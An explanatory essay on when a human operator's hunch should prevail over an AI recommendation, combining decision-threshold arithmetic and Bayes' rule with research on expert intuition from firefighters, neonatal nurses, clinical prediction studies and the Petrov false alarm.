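# When to Trust a Human Operator's Intuitive Override of an AI Recommendation

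## What an override is and when it improves a decision

An override is a decision by a responsible person to depart from what an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommended, or to stop an action the system is taking. For example, a judge may detain a defendant despite a low computed risk score, or a doctor may order a biopsy after software has classified a scan as clear. The person can sometimes give a reason, but sometimes has only a hunch, a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning and whose basis the person may be unable to state. Whether a hunch should prevail over a system that is usually right depends partly on psychology and partly on arithmetic. The arithmetic comes first because it determines how good the hunch has to be.

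McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, separate the recommendation from the decision. In their model, an algorithm uses its information about a case to recommend one of two actions, or makes no recommendation. A person then chooses. That person may have information the algorithm lacks and goals that differ from those of the system's designer. In this sense, an AI recommendation is an output that names a course of action for a particular case, and the operator is the person with the authority to decide that case.

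An operator must have real authority to override the system, so a clerk who has to enter whatever it returns is not an operator. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that seven call for "meaningful" human input, which they tie to a reviewer's competence and authority to override. Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS score for predicting rearrest, similarly wrote that staff should "override the computed risk as appropriate".

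Operators can override an AI recommendation in three ways. They can replace the answer, as when a judge detains a defendant the software would release. They can send the case for further review, to a colleague or a second test, before settling on a different answer. And where the AI acts on its own, they can stop it without having to decide what should happen instead. The European Union's AI Act has a counterpart to each in its rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something like it. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

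### Four outcomes, and why the override rate is a poor guide

When there are two possible answers and the operator either accepts the AI's or replaces it, a case can end in four ways.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Right acceptance | Wrong override |
| AI is wrong | Wrong acceptance | Right override |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes "corrective" from "detrimental" overriding. When there are three or more possible answers, an operator can also fail by correctly sensing that the AI is wrong but then picking another wrong answer.

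The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject, is easy to collect, but on its own it doesn't measure the quality of decisions. Suppose an AI is right in two cases out of three and the operator overrides a third of its answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the share of correct final decisions can then range from one third, if the operator overrides only correct answers, to 100%, if the operator overrides only errors.

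Actual clinicians fall between those extremes, but they vary widely. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis unaided, saw an AI's answer, then settled on a final diagnosis. In five of the studies, the AI was simulated. We can calculate from their published counts how often the final decision went against the AI, and how often it was right when it did.

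| Task | AI answers overridden | Overrides that were right | AI alone right | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 29% | 45% | 80% | 77% |
| Spinal X-ray | 28% | 69% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 22% | 37% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 21% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | 21% | 41% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 16% | 48% | 81% | 80% |
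| Endoscopy, colorectal | 15% | 74% | 73% | 80% |

Clinicians in the bleeding study and the colitis study rejected almost the same share of AI answers, but their overrides lowered accuracy by five or six points in the bleeding study and raised it by about four in the colitis study. The X-ray figures are rough because they are based on only 80 overrides.

Drug-safety alerts, which follow fixed rules and are much older than current AI, show the same pattern at higher rates. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that prescribers in primary care practices overrode 60% of warnings about drug interactions, and that 68% of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that prescribers overrode 78% of warnings about drugs and the kidneys, and that only 29% of the sampled overrides were appropriate.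 *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital software, advises managers against relying on a single override rate, since an override may only reflect a duplicate message or a known exception.

Making overrides rarer does not reliably make them better. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies AI helpers that override the majority vote of other AI answers, so its results apply to human operators only by analogy. For the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides turned a wrong answer into a right one when the rule required seven agreeing responses. The share fell to 54% when the rule required eight, though that figure comes from only five distinct questions.

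What matters is the operator's accuracy against the AI's on the overridden cases alone. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, made the argument about clinicians and statistical formulas. Where clinician and formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases cannot separate them. Any difference over the whole caseload has to come from the cases where the clinician goes against the formula. With two possible answers exactly one side is right in each of those, which gives

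change in accuracy = r × (2h − 1),

where r is the share of cases overridden and h the share of overrides that are right. For the colitis study that is 0.21 × (2 × 0.60 − 1), or about four points. Overriding helps if h is above one half and hurts if it is below.

An operator can improve decisions without being the better judge overall. A mediocre diagnostician can improve on an excellent AI's decisions by correcting a few of its errors and otherwise accepting its recommendations. Campagner and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where the AI is more accurate than the person and the person never departs from an answer both of them gave. In those cases, the pair outperforms either alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

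Grove and Meehl also reasoned that if clinicians' departures from a formula were usually right, clinicians would outperform the formula overall. But of 136 studies comparing the two, only 8 favoured the clinician, while 64 favoured the formula and 64 found them roughly equal. They acknowledged that many disagreements arise because clinicians weigh the same facts inconsistently, not because they deliberately make an exception, and that these could obscure a small number of well-founded exceptions. They knew of no study that had tested this.

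### The override threshold

An operator with one case on the desk needs to know how likely the AI is to be wrong in that case. Call this probability p, and let it take in everything the operator knows, including the hunch. Let A be the cost of wrongly accepting the AI's answer and B the cost of wrongly overriding it. Accepting then has an expected cost of pA, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Overriding is cheaper when

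p > B / (A + B).

The fraction on the right is the override threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same fraction for a manager deciding whether to hire. Doctors call it the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease above which they should treat, as determined by the harms and benefits. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) trace it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, so overriding improves the decision only if the AI is more likely wrong than right.

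That is a demanding condition when the AI is seldom wrong. Let e be its error rate on cases of this kind, before any hunch. Define the likelihood ratio of the hunch as how much more often the hunch occurs when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

odds that the AI is wrong, given the hunch = likelihood ratio × e / (1 − e).

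If wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it are equally harmful, those odds have to exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed (1 − e)/e. For an AI that errs in 5% of cases, that threshold is 0.95/0.05, or 19.

In 10,000 such cases, the AI is wrong in 500 and right in 9,500. Suppose the operator has a hunch against the AI in 60% of its errors and in 3% of its correct answers, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. The hunch then occurs in 300 cases where the AI is wrong and 285 where it is right, so the AI is wrong in 51% of the cases where the operator has a hunch (300 of 585). An operator who acted on every hunch would correct 300 answers and spoil 285, raising accuracy from 95% to 95.15%.

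If the false alarm rate rises to 10%, which would still make the operator sound perceptive, the hunch occurs in 950 cases where the AI is right. The chance of error given the hunch drops to 24%, and acting on it every time lowers accuracy to 88.5%. A more accurate AI requires a higher likelihood ratio. At an AI error rate of 1%, the ratio must exceed 99, and the hunch that barely improved accuracy at 5% leaves only a 17% chance that the AI is wrong.

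Four decades before his paper with Grove, Meehl argued with Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, that a psychological test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. People find this hard to apply. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree. In one of its examples, a suspected wrist fracture has a prior probability of 5%, and the scan detects 85% of fractures and correctly clears 75% of sound wrists. After a positive scan, the chance of a fracture is still only about 15%.

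The value of a correction depends on whose work the operator is correcting. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians edited case drafts written by either an AI or human clinicians. Their edits more often lowered the diagnostic quality of the AI's drafts, which were better to begin with, and generally raised the quality of the clinicians' drafts. The paper acknowledges that regression toward the mean may explain some of this.

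Two of the quantities in the formula are easy to get wrong. The error rate e should be the rate for cases like the one at hand, which can be far from the overall rate. If an AI errs in 5% of scans overall but in 20% of those from an old machine, a hunch about a scan from that machine needs a likelihood ratio of only 4. The false-alarm rate is even harder to get right, because people remember their successes. Grove and Meehl quote the economist Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". An operator who recalls the 300 good catches and forgets most of the 285 bad ones will think the hunch is far stronger than it is.

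### When the two mistakes differ in cost

Suppose the AI has called a scan clear, and wrongly accepting that answer is 20 times as bad as wrongly overriding it, because a missed tumour does more harm than a needless biopsy. Overriding is then the better choice when the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%, instead of the one half that applies when both mistakes are equally bad. In general, the likelihood ratio must exceed (B/A) × (1 − e)/e, where A is the harm of wrongly accepting, B is the harm of wrongly overriding, and e is the AI's error rate. In this example, an error rate of 5% gives 19/20, or 0.95.

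A required ratio below 1 means that the operator should override even without a hunch, since a 5% chance of error is already above the 4.8% threshold. That is an odd standing instruction, and it suggests a problem with how the AI makes its recommendations. A well-calibrated AI that weighed the same consequences would not have called the scan clear at a 5% risk. If designers have already built those consequences into the recommendation, fewer than 1 in 21 "clear" answers will be wrong, and the operator again needs some evidence of an error to override. Counting the consequences a second time would produce too many overrides.

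The asymmetry reverses when the AI reports a tumour and the operator is inclined to dismiss it. Wrongly overriding the AI then does 20 times as much harm as wrongly accepting its answer, so at the same 5% error rate the ratio has to exceed 380. Even strong unease may therefore not justify dismissing a positive scan, although faint unease may be enough to act on when the scan is clear.

People's intuitive thresholds for acting can be far from the calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues found that most physicians say they would not treat suspected tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, whereas the threshold calculated from the harms is 2% to 3%. They suggest one possible reason is that doctors give more weight to a death they cause by needless treatment than to a death from the untreated disease. That may be a defensible value or a bias, and the calculation can't settle which. Operators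 who similarly give more weight to harm from their own overrides than to harm from accepting a machine's wrong recommendation would override too rarely when wrongly accepting is the worse mistake.

The threshold for sending a case for review is lower than for replacing the answer, because review commits the operator to less. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) recommends review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it prevents. If a review costs a tenth of that loss, the threshold is 10%. The hunch with 10% false alarms, which did so much damage when the operator acted on it directly, leaves a 24% chance of a fault, well above that threshold. This assumes that the reviewer always finds the fault. If the reviewer finds only half of them, the threshold doubles to 20%, which is still low enough for the hunch to justify review.

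Medicine has the same middle zone. In one set of estimates from de Rooij and colleagues' review, a doctor seeing a stable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis outside the brain does nothing if the probability of tuberculosis is below 8%, tests if it is between 8% and 97%, and treats without testing if it is above 97%. For an unstable patient, testing begins at 0.08% and immediate treatment at 23%. Urgency narrows the range in which to check before acting, including for an operator reviewing an AI's recommendation.

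When the decision is whether to stop an action, A is the harm the AI would do if it continued, and B is the harm of halting it needlessly. If a pause would do little harm and the next step is irreversible, the threshold for stopping is very low. But interrupting a task can also do damage, so the AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise includes the risks that human intervention introduces among those that oversight has to reduce.

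All these thresholds depend on how much more often operators' hunches occur when the AI is wrong than when it is right, which only observation can show. Researchers who admire expert intuition, such as the psychologist Gary Klein, expect experienced people to do well on this measure in their own field. Researchers who distrust it, following Meehl, expect them to do poorly. They add that people sometimes reject algorithms they know to be more accurate (algorithm aversion) and sometimes accept automated advice without checking it (automation bias).

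## How experts arrive at a hunch

Experienced people often know what to do before they can say why. Herbert Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, argued that this ability needs no special faculty. A cue in the situation retrieves information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. People recognise a friend at once without being aware of how they do it, and they can't describe the friend's features well enough for a stranger to recognise the friend too.

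Simon modelled an expert's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules, which he compared to an indexed encyclopedia. For example, when a doctor notices certain symptoms, a diagnosis comes to mind. The diagnosis then brings to mind a prognosis and a treatment.

The idea grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. They relied on a stock of familiar patterns rather than a better general memory. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein,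 2009), a joint paper by a leading critic of intuitive judgement and one of its leading admirers, reports that Chase and Simon put this stock at 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and that strong players take about a decade to build it.

Kahneman and Klein point out that an answer tends to come to mind even when a person has no relevant skill. When people are told that a student read fluently at age four and are asked to guess her university grades, most immediately think of grades as impressive as the early reading, although early reading is a weak guide to grades. They have answered an easier question, how impressive the early reading was, and the resulting hunch feels no different from recognition.

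### The recognition-primed decision

Klein's own account of expert intuition began with firefighters. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about incidents that had tested them. The study, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, was first reported in 1986. Each officer told the story from beginning to end. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and went through it one decision at a time, asking what the officer had known, what else he could have done and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. The 32 incidents yielded 156 decision points, moments when at least two courses of action existed, even if the officer had thought of only one.

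The researchers had guessed that time pressure would limit officers to comparing two options. Most officers insisted that they had compared nothing, and many did not think they had made a decision. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), they had recognized a familiar type of situation and known what to do. One fire, at an oil-pumping station, looked quite different from the others.

| How the officer decided | All other incidents | Pumping-station fire |
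|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 117 | 10 |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 |
| Constructed a new option | 7 | 4 |

Recognition accounted for only 45% of decisions at the pumping station, compared with 87% elsewhere. A ruptured tank there had produced a wall of flame that took a week to contain, and none of the local crews had seen anything like it. "Our heads were like stone," their commander said. They finally called in consultants who had fought such fires before and saw at once what to do.

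Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. In the model, an expert recognizes a situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind the cues that matter, the goals worth pursuing, what should happen next, and a typical action. The expert imagines how that action would go in this particular case, adopts it if it seems to work, and modifies it if it has a flaw. If modifying it fails, the expert drops it and tries the next most typical action. Because the expert considers options one at a time and takes the first that will do, an action is nearly always ready.

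Klein later described three variants of the model, and the fire study has an example of each. In a simple match, both the situation and the response are obvious. For example, an officer walking round a burning factory to inspect it saw flames coming through a wall, stopped, and ordered hoses onto them.

In the second variant, the expert must first work out what is happening. An officer at an apartment building found a fire in a laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor to cut it off. Then he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute to the top floor and spread along the hall, so he switched from fighting it to rescuing the residents.

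The third variant applies when the situation is clear but the typical action may not suit it. One officer had to secure a semi-conscious woman dangling face down from the supports of a highway sign. He considered the standard harness, but when he imagined turning her over to fasten it, he saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons and settled on a ladder belt, which fastens from behind. The whole decision took him less than a minute. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat and was too big for her, so she slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. Imagining an action may reveal only some of its flaws, and an expert who stops at the first workable option may never think of the best one.

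### Violated expectations

The expectation is the most useful of the four products of recognition for an operator deciding whether to override. Someone who has read a situation correctly should see certain things happen next, and if they don't, the reading may be wrong. At a fire in a plastics factory, an officer aimed his hoses at what seemed to be the source of the smoke. Water that reaches the heart of a fire should turn the smoke whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. The smoke stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was burning somewhere further inside.

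In three of the 156 decisions Klein and colleagues studied, the officer had to reassess because the situation did not match the familiar pattern. One of the three has become the standard example of a firefighter's hunch. A captain led his men into a house and sprayed water on flames at the back. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought the mismatch itself was the cue, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together and here they did not.

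The story has become simpler in retelling. In the main text of the 1988 study, the captain had no idea what was going on, and the floor gave way within a minute of the evacuation. In Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, the crew had already been reassembled outside for a minute when the floor collapsed. In the more detailed account in the study's appendix, the captain was still in the house, asking at a window about a man he wrongly thought was missing, when the floor of the next room fell in, and he escaped by jumping out. He could also say a good deal about what had bothered him: "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't." He gave the interview ten years after the fire. All the versions include the odd heat and the order to leave, but they differ on the point that made the case famous, which is whether he knew his reasons.

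When events violate an expert's expectations, he learns that something is wrong, but not necessarily what is right. The captain decided to leave without knowing about the basement. Similarly, an operator who feels that an AI's answer doesn't fit the case has better grounds for halting an action or asking for a second opinion than for substituting a different answer. The feeling may also come from a gap in the operator's experience, since a case that is new to the operator won't match a familiar pattern even when the AI is right.

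### Cues that experts cannot name

Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. The interviewers went back over particular cases with them and drew out a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

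The technique, called the critical decision method, is a more developed form of the firefighter interviews. Interviewers pick one real incident, mark each point where the expert's view of it changed, and ask what the expert saw, heard and expected at that moment. They avoid asking experts why they acted, because people readily invent reasons. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* contrasts the technique with methods that force an expert's description into the format of a computer system.

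*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) examined how 19 nurses from three hospitals identified necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that kills part of a newborn's bowel. The early signs include a swelling belly and traces of blood in the stool, but nearly all of them can have a harmless cause when they occur alone. Textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late. Experienced nurses judged each sign against what they knew of that baby, and they knew which other signs to expect if the disease was developing. When they saw one or two early bowel signs, they watched for more. When two or more came with signs of infection, such as a change of colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, they usually called a doctor or the charge nurse. They treated a hard or discoloured belly as an emergency.

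Once the cues are written out, much of a nurse's hunch becomes close to a checklist, which a hospital can teach to beginners or build into software. Crandall and a colleague created a training programme from the infection cues after confirming them with nurses at another hospital. But testing the cues would require comparing how often babies with and without those signs turned out to be infected, which agreement among nurses doesn't show.

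### What the interviews leave out

These studies give a plausible account of how experts arrive at hunches, but little evidence of how often the hunches are right. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decided, not whether they decided correctly, and found errors of judgement in some cases. They did not formally check whether two people coding the same interview would classify its decisions the same way. They described the interviews as a way to generate hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

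Choosing experts by reputation adds to the uncertainty. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers in this tradition usually rely on the judgement of peers, who can tell a very good fire captain from a mediocre one. But an expert who outperforms colleagues may still do worse than a statistical formula, and when an operator overrides an AI, the relevant comparison is with the AI. Reputation may not even reflect skill at the task. Managers had nominated Militello's 14 highly experienced nurses as experts in assessing patients, yet their strategies differed little from those of five nurses with one to three years in intensive care. Militello suggests that two years may be long enough to learn. The study could also have missed a real difference because the less experienced group was so small.

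The biggest gap concerns false alarms, which people forget more readily than successes. Militello asked nurses for a hunch that had proved wrong and a case they had missed, as well as a success, which is better than collecting successes alone. But one remembered mistake per nurse isn't enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, and without that rate nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of these hunches.

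### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. Its computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. The system was not AI in the modern sense, but Petrov faced the same decision as any operator who has minutes to accept or reject a machine's output.

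In later interviews, Petrov described both a gut feeling and specific reasons for his decision, although people often cite the case as a triumph of intuition. A real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The small number of missiles violated an expectation, as in the cases Klein describes, and this may have set off the feeling. But another officer could have checked and weighed each of these reasons, and together they would have supported the same decision even if Petrov had felt nothing. The stakes also supported it. Confirming a false warning might have helped to start a nuclear war, whereas dismissing a real one would have left Soviet leaders with a few minutes less to respond. Given that difference, even a modest doubt about the computers could justify an override.

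The outcome reveals very little about Petrov's intuition, because an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the screen would also have been right that night. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how Petrov would have felt during a real attack. There has never been one, so we have one observation for one side of his hunch's likelihood ratio and none for the other. His success also cannot show that it is safe to let duty officers dismiss warnings on a feeling, because that policy would cover every officer and every warning, including a real attack that an officer finds unconvincing.

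### Hunches about an AI's answer

In the 156 decisions Klein and colleagues studied, no fire officer was responding to a recommendation or choosing from options that someone else had supplied. The closest case was an officer who had to deliberate about whether to obey an order he thought was wrong, given by a superior who had just taken over command. Klein and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that people under time pressure would either ignore decision aids that offered them options or perform worse with them, and would do better with aids that helped them understand the situation.

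Later researchers have used the interviews more often than they have tested the model on machine advice. In *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*, Baxter used the critical decision method to learn how neonatal staff adjust ventilators, so that FLORENCE, a computer system that advises on the settings, would suit how they worked. The aim was to make the system useful and acceptable to staff, not to find out whether they could spot its bad advice.

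In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud as they decided whether to override an AI's prediction. The 26 participants, mostly technology workers and researchers, either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each handled 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with the AI's prediction. For half the cases, the AI showed how much weight it had given to each feature, such as age or occupation. For the other half, it showed the two most similar people in its training data, with its prediction and the true answer for each.

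The researchers identified three routes to an override. Some participants had a strong sense of the answer and discounted the AI, like the one who knew something about truck drivers' pay. Others disagreed with how the AI had treated a feature. A third group saw signs that the AI was unreliable on cases of this kind. The first route resembles recognition, and the second resembles a violated expectation. But Chen and colleagues use "intuition" broadly, to include beliefs that people can state. A think-aloud study also cannot capture reasons that people cannot put into words, and the participants were not experts in either task.

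The participants' intuitions were fragile. When the AI was wrong and displayed feature weights, participants who had been right on their own ended up with the right answer in only 13 of 31 cases. Several said their own sense of the answer was weak and deferred to the AI. When the AI displayed similar examples instead, participants ended up with the right answer in 24 of 38 such cases.

The examples helped mainly by showing how the AI had done on similar people. The AI was wrong in 78 cases. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong about both examples, and participants reached the right answer in 20 of the 23. They did so in only 14 of the other 55. When the AI was right, it had never been wrong about both examples. Much of the successful overriding therefore drew on evidence the system displayed, rather than on anything participants brought to the task.

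The published counts for the income task also show whether participants' overrides improved on the AI's accuracy. When shown similar examples, participants overrode 15 of the AI's 39 wrong answers and 6 of its 65 right ones, so they overrode about 4.2 times as often when it was wrong. With feature weights, the ratio was only 1.3. The AI was wrong in 37.5% of cases in the experiment. At that error rate, overrides help only if the ratio is above about 1.7, assuming that rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one are equally bad. Accuracy accordingly rose to 71% with the examples and fell to 61% with the weights, compared with 62.5% for the AI alone.

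The AI erred that often only because the researchers had deliberately added cases that it got wrong. On ordinary data it was right 80.8% of the time, and at that accuracy the required ratio is about 4.2. If participants had still overridden right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the study, even the better group would have gained nothing over accepting all the AI's answers.

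## When a hunch is likely to be right

Kahneman and Klein set out to map their differences over expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled hunches only when two conditions hold, and that an accurate hunch is otherwise luck. The environment must have high enough validity, meaning that observable cues have a stable relation to later outcomes. The person must also have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

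### Valid cues

Kahneman and Klein rate medicine and firefighting as fairly high in validity. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an infant probably shows some sign before an infection becomes obvious. Predicting the price of a single stock has a validity close to zero, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted it. Long-range political forecasting has similarly low validity. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

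A valid environment can still be very uncertain. A skilled poker player loses many hands, but good bets pay off over the long run. An operator's hunches may likewise be worth acting on even if many turn out wrong, so one failed override is weak evidence against the operator's judgment.

Kahneman and Klein don't say how valid an environment must be for hunches to be reliable, and they admit that validity can be hard to determine. They partly infer it from how well experts do, as with Tetlock's forecasters, which is somewhat circular. An AI system offers a separate check. If it predicts outcomes well from information that people can also see, the environment is valid to at least that degree. If it predicts poorly, either good cues don't exist or the system's data leave them out.

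### Practice and feedback

How much practice a person needs depends on the task. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours, but a child can tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that repetition stops helping once it stops being a challenge, so 10,000 hours of elementary medical cases won't prepare a doctor for hard ones. Even a veteran can face a situation nobody has practised, such as Kahneman and Klein's example of a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding on the building's supports is unexpectedly damaged.

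Practice produces sound intuitions only if the feedback is accurate. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist who studied how people learn from experience, called environments with misleading feedback "wicked." One of his examples is an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. Many of them then developed typhoid because he had infected them, which made his hunches look correct.

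The physician's hunches would have scored well on the measures used so far. His patients fell ill when he expected them to, so a likelihood ratio calculated from his records would have been high. But a good record proves little when the judgement can bring about the outcome. An operator's overrides can have the same problem. For example, a doctor who overrides an AI's hopeful prognosis and withdraws treatment will usually see the gloomier prediction come true.

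Incomplete feedback can also mislead. Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency physicians see how patients do in the first hours but often not later, and later outcomes also depend on other doctors' treatment. The patients who come back are not a fair sample of those who left. Shop managers have a similar problem when they estimate demand. If stock is left over, they know exactly how much they overestimated, but if they sell out, they can't tell how many more customers would have bought. In experiments, people in this position underestimated average demand even when they understood the basic principles and had a financial incentive to be accurate.

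### Expertise belongs to tasks

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which occupations produce real expertise. Kahneman and Klein summarise his findings.

| What the evidence showed | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Experienced people performed well | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
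| Experienced people performed poorly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, linked good expert performance to predictable outcomes, long experience, good feedback and working on things that change little, such as soil or grain. The paper used the same idea to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. Each group had generalised from the experts it studied. Researchers who studied decisions had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at fields like physics.

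Kahneman and Klein suspect that most professions belong in the mixed row. They call this fractionated expertise: a professional has skill at some parts of the job but not others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a firm will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced.

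Expertise can vary even within a single task. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 article, notes that a clinician with long general experience may still have only a weak mental pattern for a particular presentation. Job title and years in practice are therefore weak evidence of whether a given hunch is right. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may deserve deference on one kind of shadow but not on another, and may not know which kinds they judge well.

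### The evidence against unaided judgement

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared people's forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the forecasters were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes included academic success, violence and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

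In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The scores came from 861 patients whose diagnoses were on record. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted that clinician's judgements from the scores. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on.

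Each equation only approximated how one clinician weighed the scores, but it weighed them the same way every time, which the clinicians did not. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same information twice, and Kahneman and Klein regard this inconsistency as the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result. Some of an operator's disagreements with an AI will come from the same inconsistency, and on another day the operator would have accepted the recommendation. A supervisor could test for this by putting old cases back in the queue unannounced and checking whether the operator has the same hunch.

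*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Of these, 63 favoured the formula, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the clinician, almost the same tally that Grove and Meehl had reported four years earlier. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They had a large lead in tasks such as predicting college grades, suicide attempts and job turnover, and detecting throat infections.

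These results count against unaided judgement, but they don't show that clinicians are incompetent. Kahneman and Klein observe that most of the tasks were noisy or highly complex. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. None of the studies found that clinicians had overlooked a strong cue that the formula used. The studies also compared a person with a formula, whereas an operator deciding whether to override has already seen the recommendation and can accept it in most cases.

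### Where algorithms win, and what is left

Kahneman and Klein argue that algorithms clearly outperform people in two opposite situations. One is when validity is very low, and the few regularities are so weak that people struggle to notice them or apply them consistently. Algorithms can do both. In lending, their example, few borrowers default, so it is hard to predict who will. Algorithms have largely replaced loan officers there, and Kahneman and Klein consider the results faster, cheaper and fairer.

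People also do worse than algorithms when validity is so high that almost every case follows the rule, mainly because their attention occasionally lapses. Automatic airport trains are an example. A driver who understood the system perfectly might still miss a signal once in several thousand trips.

Intuition can compete with an algorithm when cues are strong enough for people to learn but not so regular that lapses of attention cause most of the errors. An operator's hunch is also more useful when nobody can build a good algorithm. According to Kahneman and Klein, designers need to know which variables matter, have a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases, expect enough benefit to justify the cost, and be fairly sure that conditions will stay the same. A new disease, for example, can violate the last requirement by changing the mix of patients that a hospital sees.

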